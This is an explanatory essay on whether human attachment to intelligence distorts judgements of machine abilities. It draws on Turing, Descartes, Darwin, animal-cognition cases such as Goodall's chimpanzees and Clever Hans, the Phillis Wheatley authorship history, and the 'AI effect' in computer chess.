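# Attachment to human intelligence and the fair judgement of machine capabilities

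## What is the claim, and what would make a judgement of a machine unfair?

Many people regard intelligence as the trait that sets humans apart from animals and machines. The mathematician Alan Turing and later writers have argued that this attachment makes people poor judges of machines, because they deny that a machine could ever do some task or discount the achievement once a machine has done it. Critics answer that much of this discounting is sound reasoning, and that people also overestimate machines. The dispute affects how people should interpret news that a computer program has passed an exam or proved a theorem.

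Turing (1950) made the charge in a paper on whether machines can think, while discussing the "heads in the sand" objection. The objection is roughly that the consequences of machines thinking would be too dreadful, so "let us hope and believe that they cannot do so". Turing admitted that people seldom put it so openly, but thought it affects most of those who consider the matter at all. People like to believe that humans are "in some subtle way superior to the rest of creation", and they would like that superiority to be necessary, because then humans could not lose their commanding position. Turing expected the feeling to be strong in intellectuals, who value thinking more than others do and are more inclined to base their belief in human superiority on it. Turing thought consolation more appropriate than refutation, and suggested looking for it in the transmigration of souls.

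Seventy-six years later the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin said something close to this. Belkin and three colleagues wrote a 2026 comment in *Nature* which argues that current AI systems already have general intelligence. The topic is emotionally charged, Belkin told Erika Johnson of the University of California San Diego, because "it challenges human exceptionalism and our standing as being uniquely intelligent". Human exceptionalism is the belief that humans differ in kind, not just in degree, from everything else. Belkin compared the present moment to Copernicus displacing humans from the centre of the universe and Darwin displacing them from a privileged place in nature.

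### The claim in three steps

Neither remark comes with data, and each packs several claims into one. Unpacked, they are these:

1. People treat intelligence as the mark of being human, and they care about keeping it.
2. Progress in machines threatens that attachment.
3. The threat distorts what people believe machines can do.

Researchers can test each step separately. Surveys can show whether people name intelligence when asked what makes humans special. Some psychologists have shown people news of advances in AI and measured whether they felt the distinction between humans and machines fading. To test for distortion, researchers have to compare what people believe about a machine with what it does, or compare two judgements of identical work.

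None of these steps guarantees the next. A mathematician may take great pride in proving theorems, grieve when a program settles a famous conjecture, and still describe the program's ability accurately. People can also misjudge machines without pride or any feeling of threat. Turing gave an example in his reply to the claim that a machine will never have a sense of humour, learn from experience or do something really new. He suggested that people have seen thousands of machines, most of them ugly and useful only for one narrow purpose, and naturally conclude that all machines must be like that. He compared them to English children who decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French. This is ordinary induction from a poor sample, and experience with better machines should correct it.

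The remark about intellectuals suggests a way to check whether people underrate machines out of pride or because they have seen a poor sample of them. If pride is the cause, people who prize thinking should underrate machines more than equally well-informed people who prize it less. If the cause is a poor sample, people's judgements should depend on which machines they have encountered.

### Bias, capability and competence

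Anthropocentrism means treating humans as the centre, or as the standard for measuring other things. This is sometimes reasonable, as when someone compares a translation program with a human translator to see whether it can replace one. Anthropocentric bias is an error in judging a non-human system that comes from taking the human case as the standard. The philosophers Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, discuss this bias in judgements of large language models (LLMs), systems that learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next and are then trained further to answer and act. They describe it as applying human standards to these systems without adequate justification, and refusing to admit that a genuine ability might differ substantively from the human one. By "biased" they mean that the reasoning lacks justification, so a biased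 verdict can still be true.

The opposite error is anthropomorphism, crediting a non-human thing with human traits it may not have. A person can make both errors about the same system, for example by believing that a chatbot is fond of them but could not possibly find a mistake in their tax return.

A capability is what a system can reliably do under stated conditions, regardless of how it works internally. The conditions matter because a program may count letters perfectly when it can run a few lines of code but badly when it has to answer at once.

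Capability is a matter of reliable results, and one test may be a poor guide to it. Cognitive scientists therefore distinguish performance, which is what a system does on one occasion, from competence, the underlying ability. The distinction comes from Noam Chomsky's linguistics. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) illustrates it with infants, who drop their favourite toys as if they didn't know that things fall. Yet when infants watch a puppet show in which an object floats without support, they stare longer, as if surprised. They do know that things fall, and they drop toys because they lack control of their hands.

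Performance can overstate or understate competence. Millière and Rathkopf give the examples of a student who passes a test by cheating, without having the knowledge, and an anxious student who has the knowledge but fails. An LLM may similarly fail because it cannot answer in the format a test requires. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), such a model may still show the relevant competence in the probabilities it assigns to alternative completions. Yet Millière and Rathkopf find that LLM researchers almost always use the distinction between performance and competence to explain away successes, rather than to excuse failures. They suspect a decent motive, the wish to avoid anthropomorphism, but regard the uneven treatment as a sign of bias unless someone can justify it.

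### Five separate questions

People who argue about what a machine can do are often arguing about a different question. At least five questions are easy to confuse: whether the system can do the task, whether it is intelligent, whether it understands, whether it is conscious, and whether it matters morally.

The answers to these questions can differ. A pocket calculator does long division, but hardly anyone calls it intelligent. A newborn baby can do almost none of the tasks on which people test machines, but still matters morally. Even people who agree about a test result can disagree about intelligence. In *Has AI Succeeded?*, the philosopher and computer scientist Rapaport (2026) notes that among people who believe LLMs have passed Turing's test of human-like conversation, some infer that the models show signs of intelligence and others deny it. Turing also treated consciousness as a separate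 question. He granted that there is a mystery about it, but doubted that anyone must solve the mystery before asking whether a machine can do well in conversation.

Journalists also conflate these questions. In September 2026 the Associated Press Stylebook, a usage guide for reporters, posted a reminder not to anthropomorphize AI. The headline of *AI Bros Are Having a Meltdown* (Landymore, 2026) concerns whether AIs have feelings, but the article's summary gives their inability to think as the reason for the reminder. A reader could accept either claim and reject the other.

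The confusion matters for fairness because a denial of consciousness can sound like a denial of ability. Turing suspected that many claims of the form "a machine will never do X" were really denials of consciousness. He noted that listeners are unimpressed by a description of how a machine could do X, because they consider any method a machine could follow "really rather base". Someone who insists that a program "doesn't really write sonnets" may mean only that it feels nothing while producing them. If so, that person hasn't misjudged the program's ability, whether or not it feels anything.

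### A working test of unfairness

A judgement of a machine's ability is unfair if it changes when only the performer's identity changes, even though that identity carries no further evidence about the ability. Testing whether the judgement changes is fairly easy, since people can be given the same work under two names, but showing that the name carries no further evidence is much harder.

Suppose an examiner asks a student and a program to explain the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which the first line of a verse rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. Both give the same correct answer, word for word. Is it unfair for the examiner to conclude that the student understands the scheme but reserve judgement on the program?

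A model that explains a concept correctly may still fail to use it. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) report an example in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*. GPT-4o explained the ABAB rhyme scheme clearly and correctly, failed to produce rhyming words when asked to write in it, and then recognised that its words did not rhyme. We would not expect a person who could give that explanation to fail in that way. Mancoridis and colleagues argue that exams work on people because people misunderstand things in a small number of orderly ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few well-chosen questions will expose the error.

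They define a "keystone" using *f*\*, the correct interpretation of a concept, and *F*ₕ, the set of interpretations, right and wrong, that humans actually hold. A keystone is a minimal set of questions such that the only *f* in *F*ₕ that agrees with *f*\* on all of them is *f*\* itself. A human who answers the whole keystone correctly has therefore understood the concept. The inference fails for a program whose interpretation lies outside *F*ₕ, because it could answer every question in the keystone correctly and still get other questions wrong.

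Mancoridis and colleagues tested how often this happens in seven models, using 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After a correct definition, they still misclassified a little over a quarter of examples, and failed 40% of the time when asked to produce an example and 40% of the time when asked to edit one. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so these percentages can't be assumed to hold for the much stronger systems of late 2026. Whatever the percentages, we have to find out for each program whether a right answer means the same thing as it would from a student.

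Some invented numbers show how far two honest verdicts can diverge. Say the examiner starts by giving student and program each an even chance of understanding the scheme, and that either would explain it correctly 95% of the time if they did. A student who did not understand would hit on the right explanation 5% of the time. A program that did not understand might do so 50% of the time, having met the explanation over and over in its training text. By Bayes' rule, the probability of understanding after a correct answer is

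0.95 / (0.95 + 0.05) = 95% for the student, and

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.50) ≈ 66% for the program.

The examiner has applied the same rule to both and reached different verdicts. Asking questions that memory alone cannot answer would close the gap. Turing had this in mind when he compared the conversation test to a *viva voce*, the oral examination that shows whether a candidate has merely learnt something "parrot fashion". In his example, the examiner asks a sonnet writer why "a summer's day" and not "a spring day", and the writer replies that it wouldn't scan. If the program can also write verses in the scheme, mend broken ones and sort good examples from bad as well as the student does, it no longer matters whether the program memorised its explanation. An examiner who still withholds credit from the program alone is being unfair unless there is some further reason to do so.

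Part of this condition is what psychologists who design tests call measurement invariance: people (or systems) with the same underlying level of a trait have the same chance of getting each score, whichever group they belong to. Formally, *F*(*X* | *ξ* = *y*, *g*) = *F*(*X* | *ξ* = *y*), where *X* is the score, *ξ* the trait, *g* the group and *F* the distribution of scores. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* that nobody should read an LLM's score on a human intelligence or personality test as a measure of the human trait until someone has checked for measurement invariance. They compare this to a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm, which may show zero without anyone concluding that the robot is dead. In that example the human instrument would err against the machine, so a lack of invariance does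 not justify assuming that a score overstates the machine's abilities.

Professional exams raise a further difficulty. A candidate for a medical board exam has normally come through medical school, with years of supervised training, so the examiners already know a great deal about the candidate. An LLM has not had that training, and *Evaluation Framework for AI Systems in "the Wild"* (2025) points out that passing such an exam does not generally imply that an LLM has the abilities of a human who passes.

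All this concerns the ability behind a piece of work. When we judge only the work, it usually doesn't matter who or what produced it. A proof is valid or invalid whoever wrote it, and a proof-checking program can check each line without information about the author. It is plainly unfair to call a proof invalid because a machine found it, but not to wonder what else the machine could prove.

The working test cannot detect when an exam is itself unfair. An examiner who failed every chimpanzee for not speaking English would be holding chimpanzees and humans to the same standard, but would learn little about chimpanzees' capacity for language, since they may have the wrong vocal tract for English. For this reason, Firestone wants "species-fair" comparisons that allow for the different constraints on each performer. Swapping the names on identical work would not reveal the unfairness, because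 the exam prevents chimpanzees from producing the same work as humans.

### Why a motive is not enough

Even if a survey showed that a sceptic about AI badly wants humans to stay on top, the sceptic might still be right. Rejecting a belief because of where it came from is, in the usual textbook account, the genetic fallacy. Turing's objection makes this mistake easy, because it looks like a diagnosis of everyone who doubts that machines can think. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* offers a better reading, in which people who raise the objection are voicing fears about what would follow if machines could think, and have given no argument that they can't. Exposing the fear removes a bad reason for doubt but leaves any good reasons in place.

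The philosopher Klement (2002) explains in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?* why a motive for believing something proves little about whether it is true. Wishful thinking is an unreliable way to form beliefs, but that doesn't mean the beliefs it produces are usually false. A magic eight-ball, a toy that answers yes-or-no questions at random, is also unreliable, yet it is right about half the time. To infer that a belief is false from how someone formed it, we would need a process that produces false beliefs much more often than true ones, and Klement thinks such processes are rare. Finding that someone denies a machine's ability out of wishful thinking may therefore show that the denial is unjustified, but not that the machine has the ability.

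However, the essay *The Genetic Fallacy* suggests that a belief's causes are what make it reliable. People trust a move from the chess computer Deep Blue because they know how its code searches the possible continuations, even though they could never check those continuations themselves. Klement agrees that a belief's origin can count in its favour. A strong motive therefore seems to be a reason to look at the evidence directly instead of taking someone's word.

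Many sceptics give arguments that don't depend on trusting the sceptic. The linguist Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the term was a marketing term from the start and has never referred to a coherent set of technologies, since it covers protein-structure prediction, chess programs, machine translation and text generators alike. Whether or not this is right, a remark about human pride does not answer it. There are motives on the other side too, since people who sell AI systems or seek funding for them gain when others think highly of machines. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* notes that an industrialist's study of pollution from their own factory may be sound even though it is self-serving, and the same is true of arguments from either side.

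Anyone who makes the three-step claim needs evidence of error as well as feeling. Evidence of error could include people denying an ability that a machine demonstrably had, or marking down work that they praised under a human name. The evidence also has to show that people who feel more threatened make larger errors. Otherwise, the poor sample of machines that Turing described would explain the errors equally well. Turing also remarked that people who hold the "heads in the sand" objection would probably not be interested in any criteria. A sceptic who says in advance what a machine would have to do, and concedes when a machine does it, does not fit that description.

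## Why has intelligence been treated as the mark of the human?

People treated intelligence as the mark of being human long before computers existed. Philosophers first used intelligence to distinguish people from plants, animals and clockwork, usually for a further purpose, such as working out how people should live.

### Reason as what is left over

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle asks what makes a human life good. A good flute-player does well what flute-players do, so he thought a good human life must consist in doing well what humans do. He identified this human function as the active life of the part of us that reasons, after ruling out feeding and growing, which plants also do, and perception, which "the horse, the ox, and every animal" have. Living well therefore means exercising that part well over a complete life.

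On this account, reason separates humans from other living things and is also what a good human life consists of. If another creature turns out to reason, anyone who believes both has their idea of a good life at stake, as well as a fact about zoology. But it is unreliable to define humans by the traits left over after removing those they share with others. The result depends on what humans are compared with, and the remaining traits may be trivial or unrelated to each other, since cooking, as far as anyone knows, is also unique to humans.

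In part five of the *Discourse on Method* (1637), René Descartes imagined machines in human shape and proposed two tests for telling them from real humans. *Descartes's two tests for mind (and especially for animal mind)* calls these the Language Test and the Action Test.

Descartes accepted that a machine might utter words that suited what was done to it, such as asking what you want when touched in one place or crying out that you are hurting it when touched in another. But he could not conceive of a machine that could arrange words in enough different ways to reply to the meaning of anything said in its presence, which even the dullest people can do.

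Descartes's second test concerns action. A machine might do several things as well as we do, or better, but it would fail at others, and these failures would show that it acted from the arrangement of its parts and not from understanding. He called reason "a universal instrument", useful in every situation, whereas a bodily organ needs a separate arrangement for each action. He concluded that no machine could in practice hold enough arrangements to cope with the whole of life.

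Descartes applied the same reasoning to animals. Some of them are more skilful than we are at certain tasks but show no skill in others. He argued that if the skill came from a mind, these animals would have more mind than any of us and would beat us at everything. He concluded that it must come from nature working through their organs, just as a clock made of wheels and springs keeps better time than we can. Historians disagree about whether he also thought that animals feel nothing, but the two tests concern only reason.

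Descartes committed in advance to what a machine would have to do, which Turing did not expect of people who held what he called the "heads in the sand" view. Two steps in Descartes's argument look weak today. He assumed that a creature with a mind would be good at everything, but a mind might be narrow, and people's abilities are uneven too. He also assumed that every action needs its own piece of machinery, but a programmable computer runs many programs on the same parts, and current LLMs give apt replies to nearly anything people type. His warning that skill at one task is poor evidence of general ability has held up better.

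### Darwin's difference of degree

Charles Darwin denied that there was a sharp boundary between human and animal minds. In *The Descent of Man* (1871), he argued that the mental difference between humans and the higher animals is "one of degree and not of kind". His theory depended on this, because it would be hard to believe that human mental powers had evolved gradually if no other animal had anything like them. Darwin thought the mental gap between a lamprey and an ape was wider than the gap between an ape and a human, with countless steps in between. When people asked at what point on the scale animals become capable of abstract thought, he replied that nobody can say at what age children do.

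Darwin once collected more than twenty claims about what separates humans from animals. Various writers had said that only humans use tools or fire, own property, form general concepts, or have a sense of beauty. He thought the collection almost worthless, because the answers were so numerous and so different that finding the distinction seemed impossible.

Darwin still considered the gap between human and ape minds immense. He imagined an ape admitting that, although it could crack nuts with a stone, "fashioning a stone into a tool was quite beyond his scope". Much of his evidence for continuity was weak, consisting of stories from travellers, zookeepers and dog owners, such as one about a baboon that mixed mud to throw at an officer on parade. Although he had given up the sharp boundary between humans and animals, he still measured minds by their distance from an educated European's. He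 filled the space between ape and Newton partly by ranking human peoples, with those he called savages at the bottom.

### When the excluded turn out to have the trait

Definition by exclusion defines intelligence as whatever people think the excluded group lacks. The mark of the human must then be an ability that humans have and that people do not credit to that group. Each time somebody finds a new ability in the excluded group, the mark may disappear, although nothing about humans has changed.

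When an ability once treated as the mark of the human is found in others, a person who relied on it can define it more narrowly to exclude them, or choose another ability that still seems unique to humans. They can also accept the newcomers into the group, or follow Darwin and stop looking for a mark.

In 1875, Colonel A. Lane Fox, president of the Anthropological Institute, called the idea of man as the tool-making animal "clear, defined, and unassailable" in a speech quoted in *How Jane Changed Science Forever* (Wallauer, 2019). He knew that apes throw sticks and hammer nuts with stones, so he based the distinction on making tools, because nobody had evidence of an ape selecting special forms for special uses. The claim had already narrowed from using tools to making them 85 years before Jane Goodall went to Gombe in East Africa to watch wild chimpanzees.

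Goodall recalled that, ever since her schooldays, people had taught her to define humans as the animal that makes tools, according to the Jane Goodall Institute's *How a woman changed the definition of man* (2016). In her notebook for 6 November 1960, she described a chimpanzee at a termite hill poking a straw into the ground, drawing it out covered with termites and picking them off with its lips. Washington State University's *Jane Goodall* quotes her memory of seeing a male she had named David Greybeard break off a leafy twig and strip it before fishing with it. Stripping the twig mattered because it meant he was making a tool as well as using one.

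The palaeontologist Louis Leakey, who had sent Goodall there, reportedly answered, "Now we must redefine tool, redefine Man, or accept chimpanzees as humans." The Jane Goodall Institute's *Leakey and Goodall* gives this wording, and other sources differ slightly. Writing in National Geographic, Goodall described "crude implements" and "the beginnings of tool use", which left room for a stricter sense of "tool".

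The next dispute was over whether chimpanzees have culture. In an early report for the Zoological Society of London, Goodall suggested that infants learned termite fishing by watching their elders, and that the techniques were "primitive cultural traditions". Wallauer writes that other scientists criticised this heavily. In *Chimpanzee material culture*, McGrew (1990) later argued that chimpanzees meet working definitions of culture that anthropologists had devised for humans.

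Researchers have since looked for teaching. In nearly 15 hours of camera-trap footage of chimpanzees using tools in Senegal, Hernandez-Aguilar (2026), in *Savanna chimpanzee tool and fruit transfers facilitate the transmission of technological behaviours*, counted 33 occasions when a tool passed from one animal to another, mostly between mothers and their young. The first owner used tools less in the half-minute after a transfer than in the half-minute before, while the recipient used them more and got more mouthfuls. Hernandez-Aguilar counts this as a type of teaching. Biologists often define teaching as behaviour that costs the teacher something and helps the learner, whatever the teacher intends, and the footage fits that definition fairly well. But in most of the transfers, an animal picked up an abandoned tool or took one without resistance, so the footage will not persuade anyone who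 thinks teaching requires an intention to instruct.

Birds and insects have set off similar disputes. New Caledonian crows make hooked tools, bend wire into hooks to reach food, and use one tool to fetch another. Gilestro writes in *The Mimicry Trap* that critics first attributed such feats to instinct, then to conditioning, then to a narrow adaptation, and then asked for "meta-tool" use, which is using a tool on another tool. Gilestro regards this as decades of unjustified dismissal, but some of the caution was sensible. Bending wire looked like insight because wild crows have no wire. In 2016, however, biologists reported that these crows also bend plant stems when they make tools normally, so a crow that bends wire may be applying an old habit to a new material.

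The bumblebee case is more surprising, because a bee's brain has only about a million neurons. In 2017 Olli Loukola and colleagues let bees watch a trained bee roll a ball to a target for a sugar reward, and the watchers learned to do it too. When tested without the trained bee, they rolled the nearest ball, although they had seen the trained bee move one further away. They had evidently learned more than a fixed sequence of movements.

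Gilestro, who discloses that his own laboratory studies insect cognition, complains that critics answer such findings by insisting that insects must be following simple rules. That objection is worth little until someone names the rule. For instance, a bee might be drawn to any ball it has seen moving. But in the experiment by Loukola's team, some bees had seen the ball moved by a hidden magnet, with no other bee present. They did worse than bees that had watched another bee move it, so attraction to a moving ball can't be the whole explanation.

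### Anthropodenial and anthropofabulation

The primatologist Frans de Waal coined "anthropodenial" for refusing in advance to credit animals with human-like mental traits. In a passage Gilestro quotes, de Waal argues that when two related species act alike in similar circumstances, the simplest view is that they have similar motives. If a child and a young chimpanzee both run to their mothers after a fright, explaining the child's behaviour by fear and the chimpanzee's by a reflex assumes two mechanisms when one could explain both.

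The argument depends on shared ancestry. It is strong for chimpanzees, which inherited much of their brain from the same ancestors as we did, and much weaker for bees. It doesn't apply to computer programs, which have no ancestor in common with us. A critic can therefore accept everything de Waal says about apes and still ask for separate evidence about machines.

The philosopher Cameron Buckner introduced the term "anthropofabulation" in 2013 for measuring other minds against an inflated picture of human performance. Much human reasoning relies on rules of thumb and pattern-matching, though people like to think of it as careful and logical. Someone who dismisses a crow for solving a problem by trial and error is probably overlooking that most people open an awkward lock the same way. The remedy is to give people the same task and observe what they do.

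A person can describe an animal accurately and still commit anthropofabulation, because the mistake is about humans. Anthropodenial is harder to establish, since a critic who keeps asking for further controls may have decided in advance to reject the evidence, or may just be careful. The best way to find out is to ask the critic which result would change their mind.

### Morgan's Canon and Clever Hans

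The classic principle of caution is Morgan's Canon, which the British psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan proposed in 1894. It holds that nobody should explain an animal's action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one will account for it. Morgan wanted a stricter approach than relying on anecdotes, as Darwin and his followers had done.

Morgan's fox terrier, Tony, learned to let itself out of the garden by lifting the gate latch with its head. Morgan had watched the dog push its head between the railings in one place after another until it happened to lift the latch. Over several weeks, it gradually stopped making the useless movements. A visitor who saw only the finished trick might have concluded that the dog understood latches.

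The most famous warning came a decade later from the case of Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin. Its owner, the retired schoolteacher Wilhelm von Osten, would ask it a sum, and the horse would tap out the answer with a hoof. A committee of experts looked for trickery in 1904 and found none, and the horse could answer strangers when von Osten was away. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied whether the questioner knew the answer and whether the horse could see the questioner. Hans was usually right when the questioner was visible and knew the answer, and nearly always wrong otherwise. Pfungst found that people unknowingly leaned forward very slightly after asking their question and raised their heads a little when the tapping reached the right number. The horse stopped tapping when it saw the head move.

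Dozens of honest observers credited a horse named Hans with arithmetic because they had not controlled for what it could see. Hans had an unusual ability to read movements that the people around it had missed, but its admirers thought they were testing its arithmetic. Researchers who study animal minds now routinely use "blind" procedures, in which the person handling the animal doesn't know the right answer.

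Morgan's Canon guards against crediting an animal with too much, but not against crediting it with too little. It is also unclear what makes a faculty "lower", or why we should prefer the simplest account of one animal to the simplest account of a whole family of species, which is de Waal's kind of simplicity. Morgan later added that the rule allows an explanation in terms of a higher faculty when we already have independent evidence that the animal has it.

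Researchers have not agreed on a replacement for the canon. Many comparative psychologists, who compare minds across species, now treat overrating and underrating animals as errors that both need controls. They try to settle particular cases with experiments in which the rival explanations predict different behaviour, as Pfungst did with Hans and Loukola's team did with the magnet.

Ordinary statistical practice still favours the conclusion that animals lack an ability. Experimenters usually start by assuming that the ability is absent, and by convention they accept a 5% risk of detecting an ability that isn't there but a 20% risk of missing one that is. When they test only a handful of animals, the risk of missing an ability is often much higher. Failing to find an ability in six apes is therefore weak evidence that apes lack it, but researchers can easily report it as strong evidence.

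### Phillis Wheatley

People have also defined intelligence to exclude other people. Phillis Wheatley, an enslaved African woman in Boston, was writing accomplished verse in the fashionable neoclassical style by her early teens. Defenders of slavery relied heavily on the claim that Africans were intellectually inferior, and her poems were evidence against it.

In the usual story, which Gilestro repeats, eighteen prominent Bostonians summoned Wheatley in 1772, questioned her about the classics and then signed a statement that the poems were hers. Brooks (2010), in *Our Phillis, Ourselves*, found no record of such an event. The scholar Henry Louis Gates Jr. had introduced the scene in 1985 with the words "Let us imagine the scene", and later writers took it for fact. The signed statement is real, and the only known dated copy is from 28 October 1772, when many of Boston's leading men were at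 an emergency town meeting about judges' salaries. Brooks thinks that Wheatley or an associate collected their signatures there. A letter by the merchant John Andrews supports this, since he wrote that she "had a paper drawn up & signd".

The statement says that "some of the best Judges" had examined her, so somebody may have questioned her, but it doesn't say that the signatories did. There is also little sign that people in Boston doubted her. *Phillis Wheatley, the extraordinary Poetical Genius* (2011), on the history site Boston 1775, points out that sceptics would have written to newspapers or complained in letters, whereas her local reputation grew during 1772.

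The disbelief is better documented in London. Andrews wrote that the captain carrying Phillis Wheatley's manuscript could not sell it there because potential buyers did not believe a Black author had written it. *Phillis' Lost Girlhood* quotes a notice, printed with the signed statement, explaining that "Numbers would be ready to suspect" that the writings were not really hers. Eighteen people had signed the statement to vouch for her authorship, which white poets did not normally need. This is a clear case of unfairness by the working test, because readers judged the same poems differently once they learned who had written them.

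Slaveholders denied most of the people they enslaved the schooling that would have let them write such verse. So even if a London printer had never seen any by an African, his experience was no evidence about Africans' ability.

Jefferson used a different argument in *Notes on the State of Virginia* (1785). He said that love inspires poets, but that love among Black people kindles the senses and not the imagination. He then wrote, "Religion indeed has produced a Phyllis Whately, but it could not produce a poet," and called the poems published under her name "below the dignity of criticism". By this reasoning, a religious poem by a Black woman was unlikely to count as poetry, whatever its merits.

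Gilestro believes that nothing could have changed Jefferson's mind, but Jefferson's own text is less clear-cut. He called Black inferiority "a suspicion only", said that a general conclusion would need many observations, and recommended "great diffidence". Yet he explained away each counterexample. He ranked Ignatius Sancho, a Black writer whose letters had appeared in London, first among Black authors but at the bottom among white ones, and added that even this assumed nobody else had improved the letters. He acknowledged that the philosopher Epictetus and the playwright Terence had been Roman slaves, but said that they were white and took this as proof that nature, not slavery, explained the difference. He never mentioned what slaveholders like himself stood to lose if he was wrong.

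Gilestro sees one pattern in the treatment of Wheatley, animals and LLMs, but compares only the form of the argument. The wrongs done to enslaved Africans have no counterpart in a dispute about software, and Gilestro does not offer the history as proof that anyone is wrong about LLMs. The evidence also differs, since the printers could learn nothing from Wheatley's origin about whether she could write a poem. Knowledge of how an LLM learned can be relevant to what its answers show, as it was for the program that could define a rhyme scheme but not write in it.

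## When a machine passes a test, why does the test stop counting?

Once naturalists knew that apes use tools, Colonel Lane Fox changed the distinguishing mark of humans from using tools to making them. AI researchers have complained for half a century that critics treat machines the same way, counting a task as a sign of intelligence only until a machine can do it. Researchers call this the AI effect.

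### Two complaints in one saying

The best-known statement of the AI effect comes from the computer scientist Larry Tesler. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter credited Tesler with the remark that AI is whatever hasn't been done yet. In his *CV*, Tesler dates the remark to about 1970 but remembers different words: "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet."

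Hofstadter's wording is a complaint about labels. O'Toole (2024) points out in *Quote*, a post tracing the history of such sayings, that programs that do symbolic algebra, such as factorising polynomials, began as AI research and now belong to the study of algorithms. People can reclassify an algebra program without thinking less of it. Tesler's own wording is about ability, and implies that people won't call anything intelligent once a machine does it.

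Several other versions are also about the label "AI". The writer Pamela McCorduck described an "odd paradox" in which other fields absorb AI's successes and leave AI researchers with the unsolved problems. People usually credit John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", with saying that as soon as it works, no one calls it AI anymore. O'Toole found no attribution to McCarthy before October 2011, when another computer scientist quoted the line after McCarthy's death. The complaint is now dated, since companies attach the name "AI" to almost anything.

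McCorduck made the complaint about ability too, writing in 1979 that whenever somebody got a computer to play good checkers or solve a simple informal problem, "a chorus of critics" would say that this wasn't thinking. The roboticist Rodney Brooks observed in 2002 that people dismiss a piece of intelligence as just computation once researchers work out how to produce it. Turing had noticed something similar in a 1948 report that ends with a section called "Intelligence as an Emotional Concept". *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (Gonçalves, 2025) recounts that Turing thought our willingness to call something intelligent depends as much on our own state of mind and training as on the thing itself. Two people could disagree about the same machine because one of them had learned the rules it followed.

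### Pride, or a poor proxy?

Tesler blamed human self-image. Many people define humanity partly by its supposedly unique intelligence, so they define intelligence by excluding whatever a machine or an animal can do.

The other explanation is that the test was always a proxy, something easy to measure that stood in for something harder. *AI Evaluation* (2014) quotes the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's definition of the field as making machines do tasks "that would require intelligence if done by" humans. Under this definition, a task may require intelligence from a human but not from a machine that does it differently. According to *AI Evaluation*, this has happened repeatedly, and researchers often stop treating a task as an AI problem once a program without full intelligence has solved it.

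It can be rational to stop counting a test, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that in 1979 someone thought a program with general intelligence would have a 50% chance of becoming the best chess player in the world, and a program without it a 1% chance. Winning the title would then multiply the odds that a program had general intelligence by 50. Now a program wins that plainly can only play chess. If the person raises their estimate for programs without general intelligence from 1% to 40%, the next win by a program will multiply the odds by only 1.25. The test has lost most of its value for judging machines, though it may be as useful as ever for judging people.

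This reasoning needs separate evidence that the winning program lacks the wider ability. Otherwise it is circular: the machine isn't intelligent, so the task can't have needed intelligence, so doing the task is no reason to think the machine intelligent.

That gives us a way to tell the explanations apart. If people are rejecting the test because it was a poor proxy for intelligence, they should be able to name something the machine can't do. If they are protecting human status, they will discount the test whether or not they can name anything, and those with the most status to lose should discount it most. Someone may also be doing both.

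### Chess

Hofstadter, who put Tesler's saying into print, later became a standard example of it. In the same book, he guessed that no chess program would ever be able to beat every human player. *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, by Davis, quotes the passage, which says that programs able to do so would be "programs of general intelligence" and just as temperamental as people. Such a program might respond to a request for a game with "No, I'm bored with chess. Let's talk about poetry."

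In February 1996 IBM's computer Deep Blue won the first game of a match against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, but Kasparov won the match. "I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't," Hofstadter said in a New York Times report, which The Spokesman-Review ran as *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*. He said a chess player could bypass deep thinking, the way one can fly without flapping one's wings. Chabris records in *Brave New Chess World* that Kasparov lost the rematch in May 1997 by 3.5 to 2.5.

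Hofstadter changed his mind about chess just when the AI effect would lead us to expect, but he had a good reason. In 1979 he had guessed that a program able to beat everyone at chess would also be generally intelligent, and Deep Blue was showing that a program could play at that level without general intelligence. Davis, a computer scientist writing after the 1996 match, listed elementary questions that Deep Blue could not answer, such as "What is checkmate?" and whether a bishop now on a black square will ever be on a white one. It could only produce a next move of extraordinary quality. Anyone who still believed that champion chess takes general intelligence would have had to credit Deep Blue with an ability it obviously didn't have.

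The computer scientist Drew McDermott had told his students that it would be many years before a computer could challenge the best humans at chess. In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, McDermott (1997) admitted his mistake but called the program only "a little bit" intelligent, because it could not pick up a chess piece or discuss the game it had just won. He objected to its narrowness, but rejected the popular argument that a machine that merely searches through moves can't be intelligent.

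McCarthy blamed the researchers. The Russian mathematician Alexander Kronrod had called chess the *Drosophila* of AI, after the fruit fly from which geneticists learned so much. In a passage reproduced on the website of the programming system SWI-Prolog, McCarthy complained that computer chess had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had been breeding racing fruit flies since 1910. They would have had some science, "but mainly we would have very fast fruit flies". Programmers had pursued tournament wins by adding computing power, so a high score meant less.

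There are also signs of wounded pride. A March column in Science Musings (1996) described commentators sighing with relief at Kasparov's win and attributed their relief to a fear that human minds and Deep Blue "are more alike than we care to admit". Hofstadter had ranked chess with music and literature in 1979. By 1996 he ranked it below them, because he thought they required a soul, and he told the Times that he would find it "a terrible thing" if a computer produced either at an artistic level. He had tried to understand the basis of chess and found the game shallower than he had thought, but he gave no comparable evidence about music.

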